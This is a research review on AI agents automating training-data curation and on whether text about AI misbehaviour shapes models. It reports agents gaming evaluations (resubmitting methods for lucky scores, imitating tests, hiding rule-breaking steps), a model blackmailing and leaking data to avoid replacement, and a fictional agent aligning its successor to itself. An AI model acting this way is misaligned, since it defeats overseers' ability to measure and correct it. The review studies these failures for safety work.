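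The usual sampling method makes this worse. RegMix centres its random mixtures on each source's share of the available text, partly to avoid emphasising sources that make up less than 1% of the corpus, since a large model would run out of text from them. Suppose a hazardous cluster makes up 0.1% of the corpus and the total concentration, which controls how uneven the mixtures are, is 1. The cluster would then exceed 1% of the mixture in only about two of 512 mixtures. *LinMix* (2026) describes a common adjustment that flattens the proportions before sampling, in effect by taking their square roots. With 20 other clusters of equal size, this adjustment would raise that number to about 16.

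An agent could choose the mixtures deliberately instead. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats the small runs as points in a designed experiment, like those statisticians use to study blends of ingredients. For a safety filter, many of the points should have a hazardous share of zero or slightly above, and a few should have a large share so that the effect is easy to measure. Olmix provides some support for letting the small models read text that the large model won't. Chen, Murray and colleagues limited how often the final mixture could repeat text, and they got better results when they applied the limit only in choosing that mixture than when they also applied it to the small runs.

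Olmix also cannot reduce a cluster's share to zero. To avoid relying too heavily on the regression, it adds a penalty for departing from the corpus's natural proportions, and the slope of this penalty becomes infinite as a share approaches zero. A developer who wants none of a cluster has to delete it before running the optimiser.

### Raising the forget loss in the wrong way

An optimiser could meet the constraint without removing much hazardous knowledge, for example by cutting scientific papers in general, which would make their style unfamiliar to the model. Something similar happens in the last two rows of the trade-off table, where the forget loss rises because the model was trained on less ordinary biology.

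One remedy is to set a minimum gap between the forget loss and the retain loss, using retain text in the same format. In the invented example, removing microbiology widens the gap by 0.61, but then removing all the ordinary biology widens it by only another 0.04. Removing ordinary biology would therefore do little to help meet the minimum. This constraint is no longer linear, but an agent can test a million mixtures against it in seconds.

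A mixture can also appear to meet the constraint only because the regression has overestimated its forget loss. This is likely when an optimiser searches for a mixture whose predicted loss is just above the limit. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traced the inconsistent results of earlier mixture methods to inaccurate parameters in their formulas. An agent should leave a safety margin, then train several new models on the chosen mixture to check the prediction.

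Model size adds a further risk. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of a mixture's effect to subjects competing for a model's limited capacity. A small model may therefore fail to learn rare hazardous text that a large model would learn. Exam scores don't help at this scale because they are at the floor. Even for harmless abilities, *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny models tend to become inaccurate proxies when the goals include harder tasks such as mathematics and programming. CLIMB avoids this problem by continuing to train models already trained on 10 trillion tokens. A safety version could do the same only if those tokens had also been filtered.

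### Finer clusters and hazard scores

Finer clusters would separate hazardous text from more of the harmless text that resembles it. Olmix makes this fairly easy to try, because a developer who splits one topic can keep the relative shares of the other topics fixed and recalculate only their combined share and the share of each new piece. Splitting one of 24 topics into five leaves six shares to set, which takes 21 runs, or about eight H100-hours. Recalculating the shares of all 28 topics would take 87 runs. The shortcut works less well when the fixed topics affect the same tests as the new pieces, as ordinary biology would. Recalculating the biology share too would add only three runs.

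Even fine clusters group documents by subject, so a vaccine paper may fall in the same cluster as a dangerous one. A more direct approach is to score every document with a hazard classifier and divide each sensitive topic into bands by score. The optimiser can then treat each band as a separate group. An ordinary filter is the special case in which every band above the threshold gets zero share of the mixture. The optimiser could also keep part of a borderline band, or set different thresholds for microbiology and web text.

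CLIMB already has most of the components needed for a safety objective. Diao and colleagues had a large language model rate a million texts for quality, educational value, information and advertising, then trained FastText classifiers to imitate the ratings. An agent could add a hazard rating and apply it to individual documents instead of whole clusters. This would fix the coarse grouping, but not the classifier's mistakes. A hazardous document that wrongly received a low hazard score would be placed in a low-hazard band, which the optimiser would tend to enlarge.

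## What have AI agents achieved at curating training data?

AI agents can already write a rule for selecting data, train a model on the selected data, and repeatedly revise the rule based on the model's score. In published experiments, they have roughly matched and sometimes beaten methods that researchers designed by hand. These experiments scored models on general abilities, such as predicting web text or answering questions about images. No published experiment appears to have had an agent optimise a pretraining filter for safety.

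### AutoData's search over selection programs

Meng and colleagues built AutoData, an agent that searches for better pretraining data. It had to choose about 14.4 million of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus that NVIDIA made with CLIMB. Its selection programs used facts about each document instead of the text itself: its length, how varied its wording was, its topic and format, and how easily a small language model could predict it.

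Each step of the search went as follows:

1. The agent read a summary of its earlier programs and their scores, then wrote a new program.
2. The program selected 14.4 million documents.
3. Four copies of a 125-million-parameter model trained on the same sample of 880,000 of those documents, with different random seeds.
4. The agent received the average score.

Meng and colleagues ran 200 steps with each of three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) for each of two goals, which produced 1,200 programs. The goals were a low loss on held-out ClimbMix text and a high score on CORE, an average of 22 tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge.

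The best program for loss came from GPT-5.5 at step 93. It fills a third of the training set with random documents. For each remaining place it draws three documents at random, scores them and keeps one. The score is

*s* = *d* + *p*(*d* + 1)/2 + length term + density term,

where *d* measures how varied the wording is and *p* how easy the text is to predict, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The last two terms penalise documents with an unusual length or an unusual number of characters per token. The factor (*d* + 1)/2 means that easy text earns much credit only if its wording is varied. Repetitive boilerplate with *d* = −0.8 and *p* = 0.8 gets −0.72 from the first two terms, while fluent, varied text with *d* = *p* = 0.8 gets 1.52.

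The program also lowers the scores of documents from categories that score well on average, so that a few topics don't crowd out the rest. It then adds random noise, which gives each of the three documents a chance of being selected proportional to e<sup>*s*</sup>, where *s* is its final score. If the final scores are 1.52, 0 and −0.72, the chances are about 75%, 17% and 8%, so the boilerplate is still selected occasionally.

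Meng and colleagues then trained new models of five sizes on data from the best program for each goal. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

| Model size | Random selection | Program found using loss | Program found using CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
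| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

The better of the two programs had a significantly lower loss than random selection for models of up to 897 million parameters, though never by more than 0.2%. It had no advantage at 1.3 billion parameters. Even a small improvement on random selection is respectable because ClimbMix was already well curated. A standard quality classifier and a perplexity filter did worse than random selection at every model size.

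The program that performed best at 537 million and 897 million parameters came from the CORE search. At 125 million parameters it had been clearly worse than random selection, so an agent that judged programs only by the small model's loss would have rejected it.

The gains on CORE itself were not statistically significant at any size. During the search, the best program for CORE scored 7.3 standard deviations above random selection. But new 125-million-parameter models that Meng and colleagues trained on the data it selected scored 0.114, compared with 0.104 for random selection, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors.

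### Why the best of many trials looks better than it is

After a long search, the best program's score will probably fall when it is retested. Each score reflects both quality and luck, and the highest score is usually due in part to good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Suppose the true quality of the candidates varies with standard deviation *s*, and the noise in each score has standard deviation *e*. If both follow bell curves, the top scorer of *K* candidates will on average appear to beat the typical candidate by

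κ√(*s*² + *e*²),

where κ is about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.75 for 200. Only a share *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) of that lead is real. The table shows the result when true quality varies by half a point and the noise in a single run is one point.

| Candidates | Runs of each | Apparent lead of the winner | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3.1 points | 0.6 points |
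| 50 | 4 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 4 | 1.9 points | 1.0 points |

A longer search finds better candidates, but their scores overstate their quality more. With a budget of 200 runs, an agent in this example would do better to test 50 candidates four times each than 200 candidates once, which supports AutoData's use of four seeds. Extra seeds don't remove the noise from reusing the same limited set of test questions.

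Hu and Tang measured the exaggeration in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items when the loop used 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found a much smaller effect in software that chooses machine-learning models automatically. Across 58 datasets, picking the candidate with the best test score overstated accuracy by an average of 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80.

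The remedy is to retest the winner on questions not used in the search. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions were enough to remove the average bias, although a single estimate could still be wrong by about six points.

The problem could be severe in a search for a safety filter. If small models guess on all 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, their scores vary by about 1.2 points through luck alone. The lowest score among 200 completely useless filters would then be about

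2.75 × 1.2 = 3.3 points

below average. Anthropic's chosen filter lowered its model's WMDP score by 2.9 points.

### Curation-Bench and the habit of adjusting one idea

AutoData could only write selection programs, but Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary coding agents more freedom in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* Their benchmark, Curation-Bench, gives an agent a command-line workspace with a pool of training examples. The agent can inspect the data, write scripts and submit a training set, but it can't change how the model trains or how the tests work. Before each training run, the software rejects any submission that overlaps heavily with the test questions.

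In the main task, agents chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Agents had ten attempts per session, and the attempt that did best on eight tests counted as the session's result.

| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 |
| Random, average of ten draws | 31.9 |
| Random, best of ten draws | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
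| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 |
| ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| LESS, a published method | 33.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

Claude Code beat the best random draw by 1.2 points and the average draw by 1.8. The best draw is the fair baseline, because the agents also kept the best of ten attempts.

The published methods did not get the same advantage. ICONS is the strongest of those in the main comparison, but Kang and colleagues also adapted LESS, which estimates how much each example would help on the target tasks. LESS averaged 33.6 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3. By the formula above, the best of ten such runs would score about 34.1, so Claude Code probably hasn't surpassed LESS. Selecting data with LESS took about as much computation as the agent's ten attempts.

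A smaller experiment is closer to pretraining data filtering. Claude Code filtered 8.8 million image-caption pairs, and the researchers trained a model from scratch on the rest. The model averaged 0.166 on 38 tests, compared with 0.147 with the best standard filter and 0.134 with no filter. Picking the best of the agent's ten attempts might explain about 0.006 of that lead, given how much its results varied. This is the clearest public evidence that an agent can design a good pretraining filter, although raw web captions leave more room for improvement than a corpus like ClimbMix.

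The agents were reliable at the mechanical work. Fewer than ten of their more than 500 attempts crashed for reasons other than outside incidents. Their research was much less impressive. In one Claude Code session, only two of the ten attempts tried a new family of methods. The first attempt balanced the sources of the images and scored 33.06. The second added a preference for long answers, which didn't help. The other eight mostly changed how many examples came from each source, and the best of them scored 33.74.

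The written reasons were often vague, such as to "increase diversity", with no evidence that a lack of diversity was the problem. Kang and colleagues tested four ways of improving this behaviour and had Claude Opus 4.7 label every attempt. A "shallow" attempt is a small adjustment with a weak reason.

| Guidance given to Claude Code | Average score | New family of methods | Shallow attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
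| None | 33.7 | 27% | 47% |
| A list of possible strategies | 33.8 | 43% | 46% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 38% | 37% |
| Must give evidence for every change | 32.9 | 34% | 9% |
| Must adapt a published method every time | 34.0 | 67% | 0% |

Optional advice changed what the agent wrote in its plans more than what it tried. It would name a sophisticated method, then adjust the proportions of the data sources again. Requiring the agent to give evidence for every change led to better-argued attempts but lower scores.

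Requiring the agent to adapt published methods led to the best single result, 34.9. After several failures, the agent chose the examples that the model predicted worst, then dropped the most extreme ones because they were likely to be garbled. The best published method scored 34.5, even with ten times as much data. But scores ranged from 32.6 to 34.9 across sessions, so the average gain of 0.3 points could easily be chance. Codex also improved, scoring 33.5 without the requirement and 34.3 with it, in one session each.

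Scores kept rising as Kang and colleagues extended the sessions from 10 attempts to 50. Some of that rise would happen without any skill, because the best of 50 random draws with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in their study, would score about 0.2 points higher than the best of 10. When the agent had to adapt published methods, the highest score appeared within the first 10 attempts, and the extra attempts mainly helped the weaker sessions catch up.

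Agents also tend to make small changes outside this benchmark. In AutoData, each language model used one design in most of its programs. GPT-5.5 made documents compete in small groups in 91% of its programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each set quotas for categories of document in 87.5% of theirs. *CaliMem* (2026) also identifies narrow search and overgeneralised lessons in the agent's notes as weaknesses of curation agents. To address these, it has the agent predict results and use the errors to correct its notes.

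### Improving five subjects at once

A safety filter has to lower one ability without damaging others, so an agent's skill at handling trade-offs matters. In ParetoRSI-Gym, Wang and colleagues asked agents to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at the same time. The agents searched Hugging Face for post-training data over five rounds. After each round, they saw the model's score in each subject and its answers to individual questions. The final results came from questions the agents never saw.

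Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, selecting models that scored 2.3 points higher than the starting models, averaged over three base models and five subjects. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model lost 0.3. The software around the language model made a large difference. With the same DeepSeek model in all three systems, the gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. Wang and colleagues ran each combination only once, however.

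Some of the improvement was superficial. The largest relative gain was in medicine, where one model's score rose from 23.7% to 38.5%. The original model often failed to end its answer with the letter of an option, so part of the gain came from learning to format answers. Practice with the exam format can distort tests of a safety filter in the same way.

The agents also had trouble keeping their gains. In seven of nine combinations of agent and base model, the round with the best feedback score came before the last one. On individual subjects, the final model was worse than the model from that best round in 24 of 45 cases. An agent should therefore keep every version and return the best one.

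In one round, Claude Code chose mathematics examples with short answers because more of them fit within the training budget's token limit. The Olmo model it was training relied on long reasoning to get answers right, and its mathematics score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, the agent switched to long worked solutions, and the score rose above its starting level. The agent corrected the mistake quickly because the feedback covered mathematics separately.

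The most worrying behaviour for safety work is that the agents hardly read the data. In 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged, the agent chose tens of thousands of examples without opening a single one in full. It relied on short previews, descriptions and statistics.

Wang and colleagues also tried having a person review the examples an agent had found and decide which to use. With one base model, this approach scored about seven points higher on average than the best agent working alone, mainly because of much better mathematics scores. With the other two, the average scores of the two approaches were within a point of each other.

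### The nearest experiments with a safety score

Agents have improved safety scores through post-training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents on ten problems, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and excessive agreement with users. An agent would propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive scores on three to five safety tests. The search lasted up to 48 hours.

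For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is calculated by multiplying them and taking a root. An agent therefore couldn't make up for a complete failure on one test by doing well on the others. For example, a method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability.

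On all ten problems, the leading method improved on the original model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one test, the result did not generalise.

The agents' best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven problems they addressed. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 trials, which the paper acknowledges biases it upwards.

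A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, which exploits the winner's curse. Others built training data to imitate the tests or hid a step that broke the rules.

*ReSI* (2026) describes another automated loop for improving safety. The loop checks each update with a fixed "Pareto gate", presumably a rule that rejects any update that improves one measure but worsens another.

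These experiments show that an agent can optimize for several safety tests without visibly ruining a model's general ability, but not that an agent could keep a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place.

### Adapting these systems to a safety filter

Much of these systems could be reused for safety filtering, but the scores would have to change, and the systems that fine-tune a model would need a different starting model.

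| System | What could stay the same | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| AutoData | Agent that writes selection programs; small models trained from scratch; four seeds | A hazard score for every document; separate losses on hazardous and harmless text |
| Curation-Bench | Workspace, fixed training procedure, record of every attempt | Training from scratch, as in the image-caption experiment; hidden questions about the hazardous subject |
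| ParetoRSI-Gym | Separate feedback for each subject; hidden final tests | Training from scratch in every round; a subject where a lower score is better |
| Automated alignment researchers | Hidden safety test, check on general ability, monitor for cheating | Short pretraining runs instead of post-training; tests of missing knowledge instead of behaviour |

AutoData needs the fewest changes, since it already trains each small model from scratch. Its best programs would still make poor safety filters, even with a perfect hazard score. The program with the lowest loss fills a third of the training set at random, so that set would contain at least a third as much hazardous text as an unfiltered one. Gemini 3 Pro's best program fills 85% at random. Random documents help keep the data varied, which is useful for general ability, but they also let in hazardous text. At most 6% of each language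 model's programs used a simple cutoff, the usual design for a safety filter. An agent might choose cutoffs more often if its score took hazardous knowledge into account, or a developer could require one.

The new score should include separate results for ordinary microbiology, medicine and chemistry. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) warns that an overall score can favour a candidate that does better on average by damaging something important. A filter that removed all of microbiology might do well on a combined score because most of the harmless test text concerns other subjects. Separate results would reveal the damage, much as ParetoRSI-Gym's separate mathematics score revealed the harm from short answers.

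Curation-Bench's check for test questions in the training data would not be enough for safety filtering either. It guards against an agent raising a capability score by adding the test answers to the data. An agent could also lower the model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge by deleting only the documents that answer the test questions. The model could still learn most of the subject from the hazardous documents that remain. Hidden questions drawn from different documents would catch this.

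AutoData's small models also train on only about 420 million tokens each, which may include too little hazardous text to show a difference between two reasonable filters. The agent would need longer training runs or a more common stand-in subject, such as medicine.

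## Is text about AI misbehaviour a harder target to automate than hazardous knowledge?

Text about AI misbehaviour is probably the harder target, even though agents could run many of the experiments faster. An agent can write new documents about AI, train an existing model on them and test the result in about a day. But the aim is to change how a model acts, and the main test so far asks the model to choose between two written options. Two models sometimes differ in their answers to such questions but not in how they act in realistic tasks, or the reverse.

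### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model that has learned to predict text about misbehaving AIs will tend to act like them once it is told that it is an AI. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Alex Turner (2025) argued that training a powerful model on blog posts predicting that powerful models will have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner wanted researchers to build a dataset for measuring the effect and compare remedies on a small scale before a large developer tried the remedies.

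Some readers objected that a capable AI would discover the uses of deception for itself. Turner replied that text saying AIs deceive might make a model more inclined to deceive, whatever it already knows about deception. Turner also added the disclaimer "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations" to make clear that people should keep discussing the risks.

Researchers still disagree about whether text about AI misbehaviour makes models misbehave. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Anthropic is more confident. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company thinks that internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving was the main reason its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail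 in a test scenario. Training otherwise similar models with and without such text would test this explanation directly.

### Four models with different reading about AI

Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues at Geodesic Research ran that kind of test for *Alignment Pretraining*, a January 2026 study that later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters:

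- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- The filtered model learned from the same corpus after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI.
- The other two learned from the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed AIs behaving well.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.5. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad option always offers some advantage, such as more power or avoiding shutdown. Each model answered every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

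The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The main questions came from essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and each had about 2,800 matching synthetic documents of each kind. The held-out questions came from a textbook and had none.

| Model | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
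| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Text about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Text about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Filtering helped, but adding text about well-behaved AIs helped much more. After identical post-training, the filter's advantage on the main questions shrank from 14 points to 4, while the added text's advantage shrank from 36 points to 22. Filtering did little for a model that already had the added text. Before post-training, the misbehaviour rate was 4% with both and 9% with the added text alone. After post-training, it was 16% with both and 13% with the added text alone.

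Text about misaligned AIs made the model worse at first but better than the unfiltered model after post-training, much as 4chan posts did in the toxicity experiment. The good examples lost some of their effect in post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse by people, while the scenarios are about deception and power-seeking by the AI.

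The researchers then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training. In preliminary results, however, a shorter round of similar training had undone most of the unfiltered model's gains from post-training, so this finding may depend on the details.

None of the four kinds of pretraining protected a model from harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four became misaligned on unrelated subjects too.

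### Do multiple-choice scenarios measure behaviour?

The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% it would get by guessing, so part of the gap between models may reflect how well they follow the questions. A model that always picks the first option also scores 50%, because each question appears in both orders. Suppose that two models choose the misaligned action 10% of the time when they follow the question. If one answers by position on 80% of questions and the other on 50%, they score

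0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, and

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

This 12-point gap is almost as large as the filter's effect, even though the two models have the same inclinations. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, although Tice and colleagues considered the bias small. But guessing can't explain every result, because a model given text about misaligned AIs at the very end of training chose the misaligned action 74% of the time.

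A capable model can also recognise the answer a developer wants. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. This confirms that the questions have clear answers, but it also means that a low score from a capable model is weak evidence about what it would do given the chance to misbehave. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test is simple. Their models were too weak for realistic tests with long tasks and tools.

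OpenAI was able to run such tests. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues started with a model about the size of o4-mini that had finished standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Geodesic's documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, but gave them no safety training.

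On Geodesic's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In seven conversational tests, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects, though the model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario and the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

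OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily from reinforcement learning. This would explain why the bad examples sometimes helped. It would also count against filtering, which removes such text. But OpenAI tested only adding documents, not removing them, and used only one set, so its results don't show that filtering would fail.

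Other kinds of added text have changed behaviour in agent tasks. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents explaining a specification of how they should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed the specification. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another, averaged over four training seeds. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone lowered the rate nearly as much. OpenAI's experiment had no comparable fine-tuning, which may be why its documents had so little effect.

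Anthropic reports something similar for Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about an aligned AI, could cut the same kind of misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. The researchers also warn about narrow tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios designed to tempt it, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training.

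A model's behaviour can also change without a matching change in how it talks. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. In tests where the policies conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour the cheapest crew lowered this to 13%, but the two versions of the model still discussed and endorsed the charter about equally.

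### How the two targets compare

The table summarises how the targets differ for an automated researcher.

| | Hazardous knowledge | Text about AI misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Possible from the subject, with difficult dual-use cases | The subject is easy to detect, but not whether a document does harm |
| Intended change in the model | It knows less | It acts differently |
| Small models | Show an effect in loss before exams | May show no effect on the harder tests |
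| Tests late in training | Unsuitable for removing text | Useful for adding text, unsuitable for removing it |
| Stability of results | Missing knowledge stayed partly missing through long retraining in *Deep Ignorance* | Results vary with the prompt, timing and post-training |
| Adding or removing text | Removing works; adding false papers did little | Adding worked better in the direct comparison |

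Geodesic's blocklist shows how hard the labelling is. It removed any document that mentioned a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers designed it to catch all 230 examples of misalignment text in a set of 529 documents they had labelled, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. One flagged midtraining document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free networking course, though the guest had mentioned "genocidal conflict" between humans and an imaginary species of equal intelligence.

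A language model could avoid mistakes like that one, but it would still need a definition of harmful text. Many of Geodesic's good examples show an AI considering a betrayal and deciding against it, so a filter for discussions of betrayal would remove them. Edward James Young, who works with Geodesic, describes an experiment that makes harmful text even harder to define. The group trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs can misbehave only in a special mode, marked by an invented token, and are otherwise aligned. The model's misalignment was then largely confined to that mode. The same misdeed can therefore affect a model differently depending on how the document frames it.

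Text about AI misbehaviour is a harder target to automate because it is less clear which documents should be removed. Someone building a classifier for weapons knowledge can assume that a detailed protocol is more dangerous in the training data than out of it. But text about misaligned AIs improved the post-trained model in one of Geodesic's experiments and made it worse in others, so an agent would have to train models on such documents to learn which ones do harm.

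### Small models and late additions

Small models may be poor guides to these effects. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on good values into about 10% of pretraining documents. They then tested the models on dilemmas in which one option is a risky action, such as deceiving people. The reflections lowered the rate of risky choices by about 2 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 18 points in a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

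By the scaling used in the earlier estimates, the smaller run takes about 700 H100-hours and the larger one about 6,200. An agent that relied on the smaller run would probably have abandoned a method that worked well in the larger one. Minder and colleagues changed the model size and the amount of training together, so an agent couldn't tell from these results which of the two it needs to increase. The smaller model did show some effects, including better resistance to jailbreaks.

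Baines and colleagues found a similar result. Midtraining did not change a 4-billion-parameter model's behaviour at any amount they tried, up to 50 million tokens, although it did influence larger models.

Experiments on even current large models may underestimate the problem. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that the problem could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because the training data portrays such AIs much more negatively. Experiments on small models can't test this directly.

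Testing a late addition takes far less compute than a full run, even with post-training. The extra training for Geodesic's shortest version takes roughly 28 H100-hours. Its 500 million tokens of synthetic text would cost about $250 at the $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid for some of their documents. Their post-training would take about another 110 H100-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 30 hours on newer B200 GPUs for DPO. The total is about 170 GPU-hours, or 21 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 20,000 GPU-hours for a full run.

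As with toxicity, testing before post-training can mislead an agent. At that stage, the good examples seemed to work better the later they came. Models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time if the examples appeared throughout training, 6% if they appeared only in midtraining and 1% if they appeared only in the extra training at the end. After post-training, the rates were 13%, 24% and 15%, which made midtraining 11 points worse than exposure throughout training.

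Minder and colleagues found that adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve the 3-billion-parameter model's choices in the dilemmas, although it did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. Geodesic's late additions may have done better because the documents closely resembled the test scenarios. Geodesic also tried stories about good AIs in other settings, which had much less effect on the model's behaviour in those scenarios. An agent could therefore get good scores from late additions by writing documents that resemble the test, without making the model behave better elsewhere.

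Geodesic explains in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that it is moving from full pretraining runs to midtraining because midtraining is sufficient and allows work on larger open-weight models. Midtraining these models suits research on adding text but not on filtering, because they have already been trained on the text a filter would remove.

The scores also vary with the prompt. After post-training, the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one was 4 points when the models received only instructions on how to answer. It was 10 points when the researchers first told the models that they were AI assistants, and 6 when they told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. An agent that compared two filters with a single prompt could therefore choose the wrong one.

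The post-training method can matter as much as the text. In a separate experiment with a 26-billion-parameter model, Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. An agent would have to repeat its tests whenever the developer changed the post-training.

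### The case against removing the text

A model that has read nothing about AI misbehaviour may also be less useful for preventing it. One reader of Turner's essay hoped to use somewhat superhuman AI to align much more powerful systems, and doubted that it could without understanding how alignment fails. Critics also argue that a model needs this text to recognise bad behaviour in itself. For example, a model that has never read about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) might discover it less often, but if it did, it would be less able to recognise it as wrong and correct it.

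Tice and colleagues share much of this concern and do not recommend removing discussion of AI from pretraining data. They expect this would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which could harm safety research and advice to policymakers. None of the seven tests of general ability in *Alignment Pretraining* measured this kind of reasoning. In the personality tests, the filtered model's answers moved closer to chance before post-training, a possible sign of this problem. The researchers think the model had not learned much about how an AI system should behave.

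They see a better case for removing narrow technical material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model work out when it is being watched. This material is more like hazardous biology because it is fairly easy to define and researchers could test whether the model knows it. An agent could probably reuse much of a weapons filter's design. However, a model used for safety research might need the knowledge that the filter removes.

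### When an agent chooses what its successors read

An AI agent working on this data would influence how later models understand AI, and so perhaps how they behave. Models already do part of this work, since GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and several open-weight models wrote Geodesic's synthetic documents. The scenario about designing a successor came from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a system called Agent-4 tries to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself instead of to its developers.

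An agent could bias its successors without a plan like Agent-4's. If it mildly preferred stories in which AIs have more independence, its successor might learn the same preference and select similar stories for the next model. Whether the bias grew or faded would depend on how strongly each model's training data affected the data it selected.

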